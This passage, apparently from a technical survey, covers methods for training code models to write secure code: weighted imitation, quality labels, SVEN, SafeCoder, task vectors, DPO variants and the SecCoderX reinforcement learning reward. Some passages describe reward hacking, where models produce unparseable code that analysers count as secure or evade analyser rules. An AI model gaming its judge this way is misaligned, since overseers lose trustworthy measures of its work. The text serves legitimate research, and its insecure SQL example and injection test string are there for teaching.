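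The poor demonstrations came from partly trained controllers, which were worse at the task. An insecure database lookup still returns the right row, so by the usual measure of success it scores as well as a secure one, and both score above random characters. A ranker for code would need expert examples that show the difference between secure and insecure code, or a reward that falls when an attack succeeds.

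### Weighting the part that went wrong

A 300-line file may contain 299 useful lines and one that insecurely joins a name to a query. Giving the whole file a low weight would waste most of it, so it makes more sense to lower the weight of only the few tokens that do the joining. The model then learns what to write at that point mainly from other files, but still learns from the rest of this one.

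Sojib and colleagues did this for robots by giving each step of a demonstration a weight of 0 or 1. Their program, GiB, first looks for whole demonstrations that differ from the majority. It then uses the rest to learn what each step normally looks like, and drops the steps furthest from normal, wherever they occur.

In one test a robot arm had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it. After training on 40 good demonstrations and 20 poor ones, it completed the task in 15% of trials. Dropping whole demonstrations that looked suspicious raised this to 45%, and dropping only suspicious steps raised it to 70%. The size of these gains is doubtful, because training on just the 40 good demonstrations also gave 15%, and the program that reached 45% was meant to select those same 40. On four simulated tasks the differences were much smaller, with average success of 65% after training on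 all the data, 71% after dropping whole demonstrations and 73% after dropping steps.

GiB would probably miss the pasted query. It treats unusual behaviour as a mistake, and a shared error isn't unusual.

Another option is to weight each short stretch of a demonstration by how much progress it makes. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, trained a model to estimate from video how far a robot has got with a task such as folding a T-shirt. If $r$ is the estimated progress during a stretch, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across the data, the basic weight is

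$$w = \frac{r - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma}$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. A stretch with average progress gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations below average gets 0. Starting from a flattened shirt, the robot succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 8% after plain cloning. From a crumpled shirt, the figures were 67% and 0%.

Progress is a poor guide to small mistakes, however, because a demonstration can move forward overall while something goes wrong. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, therefore used the moments when a person operating the robot began to correct an error. They marked these moments in recordings of four tasks and trained a model whose estimate of progress should fall before each correction and recover after it. They then calculated the weights with nearly the same formula:

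| Training method | Average success | Average weight on mistaken actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 41% | 1.00 |
| Weights from progress alone | 63% | 0.54 |
| Weights from marked corrections | 80% | 0.11 |

Each success rate comes from 80 trials, 20 per task, so the gap between the first and last rows is too large to be luck.

A query with input pasted into it makes as much progress towards a working program as one that uses a placeholder, so weights based on progress alone would probably not penalize the pasted version. Security patches show where programmers fixed mistakes, and the lines they replaced are natural candidates for a low weight. But Risse and colleagues found that patches also change plenty of code that isn't flawed, so these weights would need checking. Omissions are harder to handle because, if the flaw is a missing security setting, the file contains no flawed tokens,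 only an ordinary line where the setting should have been.

### Moving secure answers up the page

People also give some demonstrations more weight than others, mostly the ones they see first. Fischer and colleagues collected the Google searches of 192 developers looking for help with encryption in Java. The top three results received 79% of the clicks. Those three had a 22.8% chance of including an insecure Stack Overflow page, compared with 9.2% for a secure one.

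The researchers then built a version of the search engine that reordered the Stack Overflow results. It gave insecure pages the lowest possible boost, −1. It gave the maximum, 1, to pages with a complete secure example, such as one that shows how to generate an encryption key as well as how to use it, and 0.1 to other secure pages. They separated the two kinds of secure page because a developer who finds a secure but incomplete snippet has to keep searching, and may find the missing piece on an insecure page. With the new order, the chance of an insecure page appearing in the top three results fell almost to zero.

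In an experiment to measure the effect on code, 218 developers worked on three short encryption tasks with either the ordinary search results or the reordered ones, assigned at random. Of the labelled Stack Overflow pages that developers clicked on, 84% were insecure in the group with ordinary results, and about 33% in the group with reordered results.

The effect on the code people wrote was much weaker. Among developers with reordered results, those who searched more than the median submitted an average of 1.9 secure solutions out of three, and the others submitted 1.6. With ordinary results, the average was about 1.6 however much people searched. Fischer and colleagues report a significant improvement, but the significant result was the link between searching and security within the group with reordered results. Being in that group had no significant effect by itself. Developers also chose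 how much to search, and the group with reordered results happened to include more people who searched little and solved only one task. The experiment therefore modestly supports the idea that reordering helps those who use it.

The secure results don't seem to have left heavy users with less working code. They submitted 2.58 working solutions on average, slightly more than the control group's 2.5.

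A search engine can't easily judge every page by hand, so Fischer and colleagues also tried moving insecure pages down the results and ranking the secure ones by their Stack Overflow votes. On a scale where 1 is the ideal order for security, this scored 0.86, compared with 0.89 for their full method and 0.45 for Google. This ranking still requires someone to know which pages are insecure.

### Quality labels

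A developer can label flawed demonstrations as flawed instead of removing them or giving them less weight. Before each piece of training text, the developer puts a marker that shows whether the text is good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, each after its own marker. To get good output after training, the developer begins the prompt with the marker for good text.

Here is the insecure lookup with labels, using comments in place of the markers:

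```python
# quality: good
def find_user(con, name):
# quality: bad
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
# quality: good
    return con.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The model can learn from this example how to name the function, how to run a query and what a bad query looks like. When it later writes a query after the "good" marker, the matching examples are the ones with placeholders. Labelling single lines is awkward, though, because the last line is safe only if the query is, so an analyser could reasonably put its warning on either line.

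The labels are only as good as the detector that produced them. Let $r$ be the detector's recall and $f$ the share of secure code that it wrongly flags. For a task where a share $s$ of the demonstrations are insecure, the ideal model's output after the "good" marker is insecure with probability

$$\frac{s(1-r)}{s(1-r) + (1-s)(1-f)}$$

The examples labelled secure contain the same share of insecure code as the data left by a filter with the same detector. With 70% insecure lookups and the error rates of the Android classifier, that share is 35%. Labels can't remove flaws that the detector missed, but they may let the model learn other things from the bad examples. If all the demonstrations of printing XML are flawed, a filtered model has none to learn from, and a reweighted one copies the flaw. A labelled model has at least seen how to print XML, and it has seen good code for other tasks.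 It would take an experiment to find out whether it can combine the two.

### Labels compared with filters and weights

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small language models from scratch with several of these methods. They aimed to reduce toxic text, personal data such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks PEP 8, the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

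Besides labels and filtering, the researchers tried two forms of reweighting and a method called unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every token in the bad text. They measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much stronger model, GPT-3 or Codex, and with tests such as HumanEval.

| Method | Effect on bad output | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
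| Labels | Largest reduction for toxicity and personal data, second largest for code style | Close to ordinary training on language tests, worse on HumanEval |
| Filtering | Largest reduction for code style, strong on the others | Further from the stronger model on personal data and code, but equal to ordinary training on HumanEval with 100 attempts per problem |
| Unlikelihood | Large reduction for toxicity, small for the others | Lowest HumanEval scores |
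| Reweighting | Small reductions | Clearly further from the stronger model |

Labels cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and Korbak and colleagues recommend them as the best overall choice. For code, however, filtering produced cleaner style than labels and did at least as well on HumanEval. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which describes the experiments in more detail, gives a reason for caution about the other measure of ability, which uses text from GPT-3. That text has no quality labels, so it is unfamiliar to a model trained with them, and the measure may exaggerate the model's loss of ability.

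The comparison between labels and filtering also wasn't quite even. The filter dropped whole documents with a poor average score, while the labels applied to single sentences or lines. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked much better at this finer scale, so part of their advantage over filtering may come from being applied more precisely.

The poor result for reweighting contrasts with its success in robotics. Korbak's simpler version multiplied the loss on each piece of text by

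$$e^{R/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. A definitely toxic sentence has a score of −1 and a clean one a score of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the toxic sentence would still count for 37% as much as the clean one, whereas the robot methods often gave mistakes a weight near zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers tried different values of $\beta$.

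For personal data, labels also worked better when the model saw them from the start. A model that saw labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, while models that first trained normally and saw labels only for the second half or last tenth of the data scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, respectively. If the same is true of insecure code, it is easier to avoid teaching a model to write it than to correct the model afterwards.

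Labels didn't protect the models from someone trying to elicit bad output. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that elicited it, every model's output kept getting worse. On personal data, the model with labels from the start was as bad after ten rounds as the model with late labels was after one. A coding assistant faces a milder version of the same pressure when a programmer has an insecure project open.

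The markers are part of the text the model learns to predict, so the model could produce the "bad" marker halfway through its answer and then continue with the kind of text that marker labels. To prevent this, the researchers blocked both markers while the model was writing in the toxicity and personal-data experiments.

This study did not examine vulnerabilities. A style checker can find nearly every breach of a style guide because the rules cover things visible in the text, such as spacing. Security labels would contain many more errors.

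### SVEN and SafeCoder

Researchers soon adapted these ideas to existing code models, which avoided the cost of pretraining. In *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev introduced SVEN, which adds something like a quality label to a finished model:

1. Collect pairs of functions from before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. The set includes 803 pairs in Python, C and C++, covering nine types of weakness, according to Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, who later reused it.
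2. Leave the model's own parameters alone, and create two prefixes. Each is a list of adjustable numbers that goes in front of the model's input, as if it were the model's memory of some earlier text.
3. Train the two prefixes together, so that one makes the secure versions more likely and the other makes the vulnerable versions more likely.
4. Attach the secure prefix when writing code for users. The vulnerable prefix is for testing how badly the model could behave.

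A prefix can express more than a written instruction such as "write secure code", because its numbers don't have to correspond to real words. In one of He and Vechev's examples, the model completes a function that produces a web page. It tends to clean the user's input before putting it on the page when given the secure prefix, but not when given the vulnerable one.

Pairing the insecure and fixed versions of a function helps separate the flaw from the skill, because both versions do the same job and differ mostly in the fix. In an ordinary collection, secure and insecure files also differ in age, author and purpose, so a model could learn to associate the label with any of these instead of with security.

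SafeCoder, which He, Vechev and two colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the model itself. It combines three losses. One is the usual loss on general programming examples, which protects the model's ability to write working code. The other two concern pairs like SVEN's, and focus on the tokens that the fix changed:

$$L_{\text{fixed}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t^{\text{fixed}}) \qquad L_{\text{flawed}} = -\sum_{t} \log\bigl(1 - P(x_t^{\text{flawed}})\bigr)$$

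Training on a flawed demonstration and its fixed version can combine two losses. The first falls when the model gives the fixed tokens a higher probability. The second, called the unlikelihood loss, falls when the model gives the flawed tokens a lower probability. A flawed token with a probability of 0.7 adds 1.20 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11. The unlikelihood loss therefore trains the model to avoid the flawed version, whereas a weight of zero only stops the model from learning it.

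The two losses have different effects whenever there are more than two ways to write something. Suppose a model joins the name to the query with a plus sign 50% of the time, inserts it with Python's string formatting 20% of the time and uses a placeholder 30% of the time. The first two are equally insecure. If training only discouraged the plus sign, the model might switch to string formatting. Raising the probability of the placeholder at the same time shifts the model towards the secure option.

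Unlikelihood training had the worst HumanEval scores in Korbak's comparison, which applied it to every token of a bad line. SafeCoder applies it to fewer tokens and also trains on general examples, which should limit the damage to coding ability. These changes also make training more resource-intensive, since the training set has more than 34,000 examples.

### Subtracting the insecure direction

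Wang and colleagues took another approach with SecVecCoder. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to prefer the secure half of SVEN's pairs and another copy to prefer the insecure half. They then subtracted the original's parameters from each copy's. The two differences are called task vectors, and each records how training on one kind of example changed the model. Write $O$ for a parameter's value in the original, $S$ for its value in the secure copy and $I$ for its value in the insecure copy. The final model adds the secure difference to the original and subtracts one and a half times the insecure one:

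$$O + (S - O) - 1.5\,(I - O)$$

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the original, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.48 in the insecure one. Its final value is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.56, which is further in the secure direction than the secure copy's 0.53.

This works only if the two copies learn different things. When Wang and colleagues trained them by ordinary imitation, the two task vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.33 and 0.77 across six models (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Both copies had learned mostly the same skill because their training functions did the same jobs, and the flaw was a small part of the change. A form of preference training focused on the differing tokens lowered the similarity to between −0.73 and 0.03.

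They tested the result on 17 programming tasks, and each model wrote 100 answers per task. An answer counted only if it passed the functional tests and the static analyser CodeQL found no vulnerability of the relevant type. The table gives these joint scores as percentages:

| Model | Original | SVEN | SafeCoder | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 66.5 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 90.4 |
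| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.6 | 49.4 | 69.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.1 | 75.5 | 79.3 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 74.8 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 58.2 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 70.6 |

SecVecCoder improved every model by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points and took at most an eighth as long to train as SafeCoder. SVEN made the smallest model worse. A larger share of that model's code was secure, but the share that worked fell from 83% to 68%.

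SecVecCoder's lead is probably somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues chose the factor of 1.5 because it gave the best average on the same 17 tasks they used to compare the methods. Larger factors sometimes produced code that no longer worked. The comparison also covers only 17 tasks and small models, with at most seven billion parameters.

The insecure demonstrations were more useful than the secure ones. Leaving out the insecure task vector lowered the joint score by 11.1 points on average, compared with 8.0 for the secure one. The method subtracts the insecure vector, which a developer could not have computed after deleting every flawed function.

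SecVecCoder still improved all six models on 12 further tasks, which covered four types of weakness missing from SVEN's pairs. On the two StarCoder2 models, SafeCoder scored 19 to 30 points higher than SecVecCoder, probably because SafeCoder's training data included three of the four types.

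## Training on preferences and rewards for secure code

Demonstrations show how often programmers chose each way of writing a lookup, but not which way is better. If 70% of them pasted the name into the query, behaviour cloning trains the model to do the same 70% of the time. A comparison records which version someone judged better. If they prefer the placeholder, that preference can outweigh the demonstrations, however many programmers pasted the name in.

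Comparisons also narrow down what people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't do this. A reward function that values every action equally fits any set of demonstrations, but one strict preference rules it out. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out how quickly further comparisons narrow the possibilities if the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. Each comparison then eliminates the weights on one side of a boundary. If the boundaries are random, seven comparisons eliminate about 99% of the possibilities. Real comparisons often overlap, so a developer would need more. The argument also depends on the judge's preferences reflecting what people want.

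### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Suppose a developer ranks three programs that each make five database queries. The worst pastes input into all five queries, the next into three and the best into one. A reward that falls with each query containing pasted input explains this ranking. That reward is highest for a program that pastes input into none of its queries, even though the developer never ranked such a program. An imitator of the best program would still paste input into one query in five.

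T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) automates this reasoning. A neural network gives a reward to every moment of a demonstration, and the rewards add up to a total, $\hat{R}$. Training adjusts the network until the totals agree with the ranking, using this probability that demonstration $j$ is better than demonstration $i$:

$$P(j \text{ beats } i) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(j)}}{e^{\hat{R}(i)} + e^{\hat{R}(j)}}$$

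Reinforcement learning then trains a new controller to collect as much of the learned reward as it can.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. They used 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained controllers and hid the score on the screen. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. But in Hero, T-REX scored 0, against 13,235 for the best demonstration. The learned reward for Pong was also partly wrong, since it favoured long games over winning ones.

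T-REX can learn from an imperfect ranking. With a simulated hopping robot, it still worked when up to about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Paid workers who compared videos of the Atari demonstrations were right 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked on simulated robots when Brown and colleagues ranked later demonstrations higher, because the controllers had been improving with practice. The versions in a Stack Overflow snippet's edit history could be ranked the same way, but that ranking would be a poor one for security, since revisions seldom removed weaknesses in Jallow and Bugiel's newer data.

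D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) does not need a judge. It clones the demonstrator, then makes the clone act at random some of the time. More random actions generally mean worse performance, so D-REX ranks the clone's attempts by how often it acted at random. The resulting controllers beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, though Brown and colleagues reported the best of three training runs for each task.

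This shortcut would probably fail for insecure code. D-REX rewards features that are more common in clean runs than in noisy ones, and features equally common in both have no effect. If every demonstrator pastes names into queries, the clean clone does too, while the random tokens in noisy runs garble the query. The learned reward could therefore be higher for code that contains the pasted query.

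The theory behind D-REX gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrators:

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$J^*$ is the best possible total reward and $J_D$ is the demonstrators' average. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any step, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new controller falls short of ideal behaviour, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step means the demonstrators' average must be more than 2 below the best possible total. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to surpass than good ones, and a controller trained on a reward that does not account for vulnerabilities may not surpass anyone on security.

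Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which a ranking-based method keeps a fixed error, even though the same demonstrators contain enough information to make the error as small as desired. Rankings need one demonstrator to be better than another. If one programmer writes secure queries but careless encryption, and another does the reverse, neither deserves the higher rank, though a learner could benefit from both.

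### Direct preference optimisation

Developers of language models often skip the separate reward network. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model on the comparisons themselves. Let $y^+$ be the preferred answer to a request $x$, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\pi_0$ the model before this training. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

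where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The formula has the same shape as the one in T-REX, but an answer's reward is now how much more likely the model has become to write it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

Take a model that pastes the name into 70% of its lookups and uses a placeholder in the other 30%. The developer prefers the placeholder. With $\beta = 1$, these are the losses for the original model and three possible results of training:

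| Model | Placeholder | Pasted name | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Somewhat more secure | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Mostly broken | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.19 |
| Mostly secure | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |

The third model has become worse at writing secure lookups, and 70% of its output matches neither answer in the preference pair. Its loss is still lower than the second model's because DPO compares only those two answers, and the pasted name has become much rarer relative to the placeholder. The mostly secure model has the lowest loss of the four, so training can still reach it, but the formula doesn't prevent training from producing the broken third model along the way.

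### Pairs of secure and insecure code

DPO needs thousands of pairs of secure and insecure code, but few programmers publish an insecure function next to its fix. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) used GPT-4o to write both. The researchers collected 534 descriptions of security problems from the CWE website and the manuals of two static analysers, and listed 75 Python libraries that programmers often misuse. They combined the descriptions and libraries into 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a task, an insecure solution, a secure solution and an explanation of the difference.

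The analysers found problems in 37.4% of the solutions that GPT-4o wrote to be secure. Sending the warnings back to GPT-4o for one round of corrections cut this to 12.7%. Three rounds cut it to 9.4%, but the code became overengineered, and models trained on it wrote less useful programs. The researchers therefore stopped after one round. The final set has 9,987 examples covering 431 types of weakness, and at least one in eight of the answers meant to be secure still triggers a warning.

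The two answers in a pair are nearly identical, which is a problem for ordinary preference training. A loss over the whole answer lowers the probability of everything in the rejected lookup, including the correct line that fetches the rows. The researchers argue that the shared tokens outweigh the few that matter.

Their method, localized preference optimisation, compares only the tokens that differ. If $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the positions of those tokens in the secure and insecure versions, the comparison is

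$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_{t \in D^+} \log \pi(y^+_t) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_{t \in D^-} \log \pi(y^-_t)$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length and each probability depends on the text before that token. The full loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha\sum_{t \notin D^+} \log \pi(y^+_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin by which the secure tokens should outscore the insecure ones. The last sum is the ordinary imitation term for the rest of the secure answer, weighted by $\alpha$. For the lookup, $D^+$ would contain the question mark and the separately passed name, and $D^-$ would contain the quotation marks and plus signs around the pasted name.

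The imitation term was necessary because, without it, models learned to write incoherent code that the analysers couldn't parse. The analysers reported no flaws in this code, so it counted as secure. The mostly broken model in the table above is a similar case.

The researchers trained four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. They first taught each model to explain the likely weakness before writing the secure code, then applied the localized loss. They report that the method cut security problems by 19% to 40% on four tests and raised scores on two ordinary coding tests by 3% to 10%. The higher coding scores are reassuring because this training can easily break code. The security gains are less certain because one of the four tests came from the same GPT-4o dataset, and the researchers judge security mainly with analysers like those that helped clean the training data.

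ProSec, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds its preference pairs around the weaknesses of the model it trains. It generates programming tasks likely to provoke a particular vulnerability, collects the model's insecure answers and produces corrected versions. It then trains the model with SimPO, a variant of DPO that compares average probabilities per token and needs no copy of the original model. The training data also includes general coding examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

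This protection wasn't enough in tests by a rival team, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026). In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, they found that ProSec raised the secure share of CodeLlama 7B's output from 64% to 77% on the CyberSecEval benchmark, but lowered its functionality score on the same tasks from 36 to 14 out of 100. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern. The team had to train its own ProSec version of the larger Qwen model and used training pairs that ProSec's developers had made for CodeLlama, which probably put ProSec at a disadvantage there.

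### Rewarding the model's own attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers from the model for each request. A judge scores the answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes ten lookups, seven that paste in the name and three that use a placeholder. If the judge only runs ordinary tests, all ten pass and get the same score. No answer beats the average, so training leaves the insecure share at 70%. If the judge instead gives 1 to secure lookups and 0 to insecure ones, the average is 0.3. The three lookups with placeholders score 0.7 above the average and the seven with pasted names score 0.3 below it, so training shifts the model towards placeholders.

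*SecureCodeRL* (2026) rewards code for passing tests and deducts points for serious warnings from the analyser Bandit. It also gives partial credit, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero. If code had to pass every test to earn any reward, and almost no attempt did, all ten attempts would score zero in nearly every group.

Training for secure code can run into the same problem. If a model writes the secure version only 1% of the time, about 90% of groups of ten answers contain no secure answer to reward. Preference pairs avoid this because the secure version comes from another source. Reinforcement learning works best when the model can already write secure code but seldom does. Wu and colleagues believe this is true of the models they trained.

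### SecCoderX

Wu and colleagues' method, SecCoderX, starts with collections of real vulnerable functions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to suggest other projects in which similar code might appear. It then used these projects to write about 24,000 programming tasks in five languages, each likely to lead a model to write code with one of 24 types of weakness. The tasks come without solutions because the model being trained has to attempt them itself.

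A second model, the vulnerability reward model, judges the attempts. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 37,000 labelled functions, each paired with a GPT-4.1 explanation that describes what the code does, lists possible weaknesses and checks each one. They then rewarded it for correct judgments on further examples. During SecCoderX training, the model is also given the type of weakness each task is likely to provoke, so it can check for that one rather than for any possible flaw.

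Writing tests for 24,000 tasks would have been too expensive, so SecCoderX protects function indirectly. It compares each attempt with what the model wrote for the same task before training, and adds up four terms:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

- $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the answer has the right format.
- $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the judge finds the code secure, and otherwise 0.
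- $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the number of lines is between 30% below and 50% above the original. It is −0.5 for code that is 30% to 50% shorter and −2 for anything outside those limits.
- $r_{\text{ast}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the code's grammatical structure is to the original's, ignoring names.

The formula gives these rewards for some invented attempts:

| Attempt | Change in length | Similarity | Reward |
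|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, same as the original | 0% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Secure, with a small fix | 0% | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Secure, but does a different job | 0% | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Secure, with a tidier method | −40% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Empty | −100% | 0 | −3.0 |

The reward effectively discourages the model from writing nothing in order to be safe. It does much less to discourage code of the right length that does the wrong job, which still scores far higher than a working but vulnerable answer. It also penalizes good fixes that shorten the code, such as replacing many lines of home-made input cleaning with a placeholder. And if the model's original answer didn't work, the reward encourages it to write something similar.

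The results were nonetheless better than this suggests. The table gives average joint scores on two benchmarks, with partial credit for code that partly works:

| Model | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 20.0 | 17.2 | 11.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 28.4 | 19.5 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.5 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 35.8 |

SecCoderX was the only method that improved every model. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as about 10%, which is relative to the original score. The absolute gain is 2 to 3.5 percentage points. SecCoderX hardly changed function scores on the security tasks, while SafeCoder and ProSec lowered them for all three models.

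SafeCoder's poor results conflict with the SecVecCoder comparison, where it raised the joint scores of both Qwen models. That comparison used only 17 tasks, whereas Wu and colleagues used a broader set. Wu and colleagues also started with models that had already learned to follow instructions, and SafeCoder's extra training may have undone some of that learning.

The researchers also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the vulnerability term, the secure share of the larger Qwen model's output fell by six percentage points, almost to its starting level. Removing the length term had nearly the same effect, perhaps because that term steers the model toward small repairs. Without the similarity term, functionality fell by 5.6 points, but security rose by 2.0 and the joint score by 0.5. The similarity term therefore preserves working code but makes the output somewhat less secure,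 and on this evidence the two effects roughly cancel out.

### How a poor judge affects training

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) treats security, like correctness, as a preference with an objectively best answer, unlike a preference for short or simple code. This holds for the database lookup, but Verdi's trained reviewers barely agreed on which C++ snippets were vulnerable. Preference training teaches a model to copy its judges' choices, including their mistakes, much as behaviour cloning teaches it to copy its demonstrators.

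Suppose the judges prefer the placeholder in a share $p$ of comparisons, and that the model can write only a placeholder or a pasted name. Setting the slope of the average DPO loss to zero gives the ideal model:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{placeholder})}{\pi(\text{pasted})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{placeholder})}{\pi_0(\text{pasted})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the model starts with 30% placeholders, it ends up with these shares:

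| Judges who prefer the placeholder | Placeholders with β = 1 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 39% | 96% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 22% | 0.7% |

A small $\beta$ acts like a low sampling temperature, removing the judges' occasional slips but amplifying any mistake that most of them share.

### Stack Overflow votes

Stack Overflow votes are an obvious source of preferences because millions of programmers have already cast them. But the voters belong to the same community that wrote the insecure snippets, and they usually want code that works.

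In the Android study, secure answers had an average score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4, a difference too small to be much of a guide to security. Fischer and colleagues also compared insecure answers with and without a security warning in the comments. Those with a warning averaged 15.5, and those without averaged 6.2. Both figures are above the 4.4 average for insecure answers, so they presumably cover a different selection, perhaps only snippets that turned up in apps. The answers with warnings also had more views, which would bring in more votes as well as more warnings. Even so, the warnings clearly hadn't pushed the scores down. Fischer and colleagues point out that the person who writes a warning can downvote the answer only once.

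Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, studied the question more closely. They labelled 1,429 answers about Java security, of which 644 were insecure:

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views | about 18,700 | about 36,500 |
| Accepted by the person who asked | 38% | 37% |

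A few very popular answers may account for the difference in average scores. A test that compares the answers' ranks found no significant difference ($p = 0.97$), so a secure answer outscored an insecure one about as often as the reverse. In the formula above, this corresponds to a judge who is right half the time, and training on such votes would leave the model about as insecure as it began.

In votes on random number generation, insecure answers scored significantly higher than secure ones. The size of the effect implies that an insecure answer would beat a secure one in about 79% of comparisons that weren't ties. With $\beta = 1$, training on those votes would reduce a 30% share of secure answers to 10%. Only about 30 answers fell into this category, so these estimates are very imprecise.

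The answerer's reputation was hardly a better guide. Users with at least 20,000 reputation points, whom the site trusts to edit other people's posts, had written 208 of the answers, and 71 of these (34%) were insecure. People earn reputation for answers on any topic, so an expert in Android screens can have a high score and know little about encryption. Warnings were also scarce. In the largest group of near-identical insecure answers, 25 of 32 had no warning on the page, and the people who asked had accepted 13 of them.

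The 2019 sample contains only code that appeared on the site at least twice, so it represents popular suggestions better than rare ones. A developer building a preference dataset would probably favour popular suggestions too. Votes may still help choose among answers already known to be secure, as they did in the search-engine experiment.

### Analysers, AI reviewers and attacks

A static analyser applies the same rules to every answer and is inexpensive to run. But when it judges answers during training, the model can learn to satisfy its rules in whatever way is easiest. For example, the model can earn the full reward by switching to a form of pasted query that the analyser has no rule for. Wu and colleagues add that thorough analysers such as CodeQL are slow, cover only certain weaknesses and languages, and often need a complete program that compiles, while a model in training produces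 thousands of separate functions. In their tests, the analysers were slower and less accurate than their reward model.

AI reviewers can read incomplete code and look for weaknesses that nobody has written a rule for. They aren't very accurate, however. This table gives their average results on four collections of labelled functions, where F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$:

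| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 88% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 62% | 56% | 58% |
| SecCoderX reward model | 59% | 81% | 68% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that their small model has the highest F1 score. But if half of the functions are vulnerable, a program that called every function vulnerable would have an F1 score of 67%, with 50% precision and 100% recall. On the same assumption, the SecCoderX judge flags 81% of the vulnerable functions and about 56% of the secure ones. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

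Such a judge can still be useful in training. Secure code would get the vulnerability reward about 44% of the time and insecure code about 19%, so over thousands of attempts secure code would earn more reward. Random errors slow learning without changing its direction. But if the judge always mistakes a particular safe method for a vulnerability, the model learns to avoid that method, however many attempts it makes.

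An exploit test attacks the code and checks what happens. For the database lookup, one extra line is enough:

```python
assert find_user(con, "alice") == [("alice", "alice@example.org")]
assert find_user(con, "tom' OR '1'='1") == []
```

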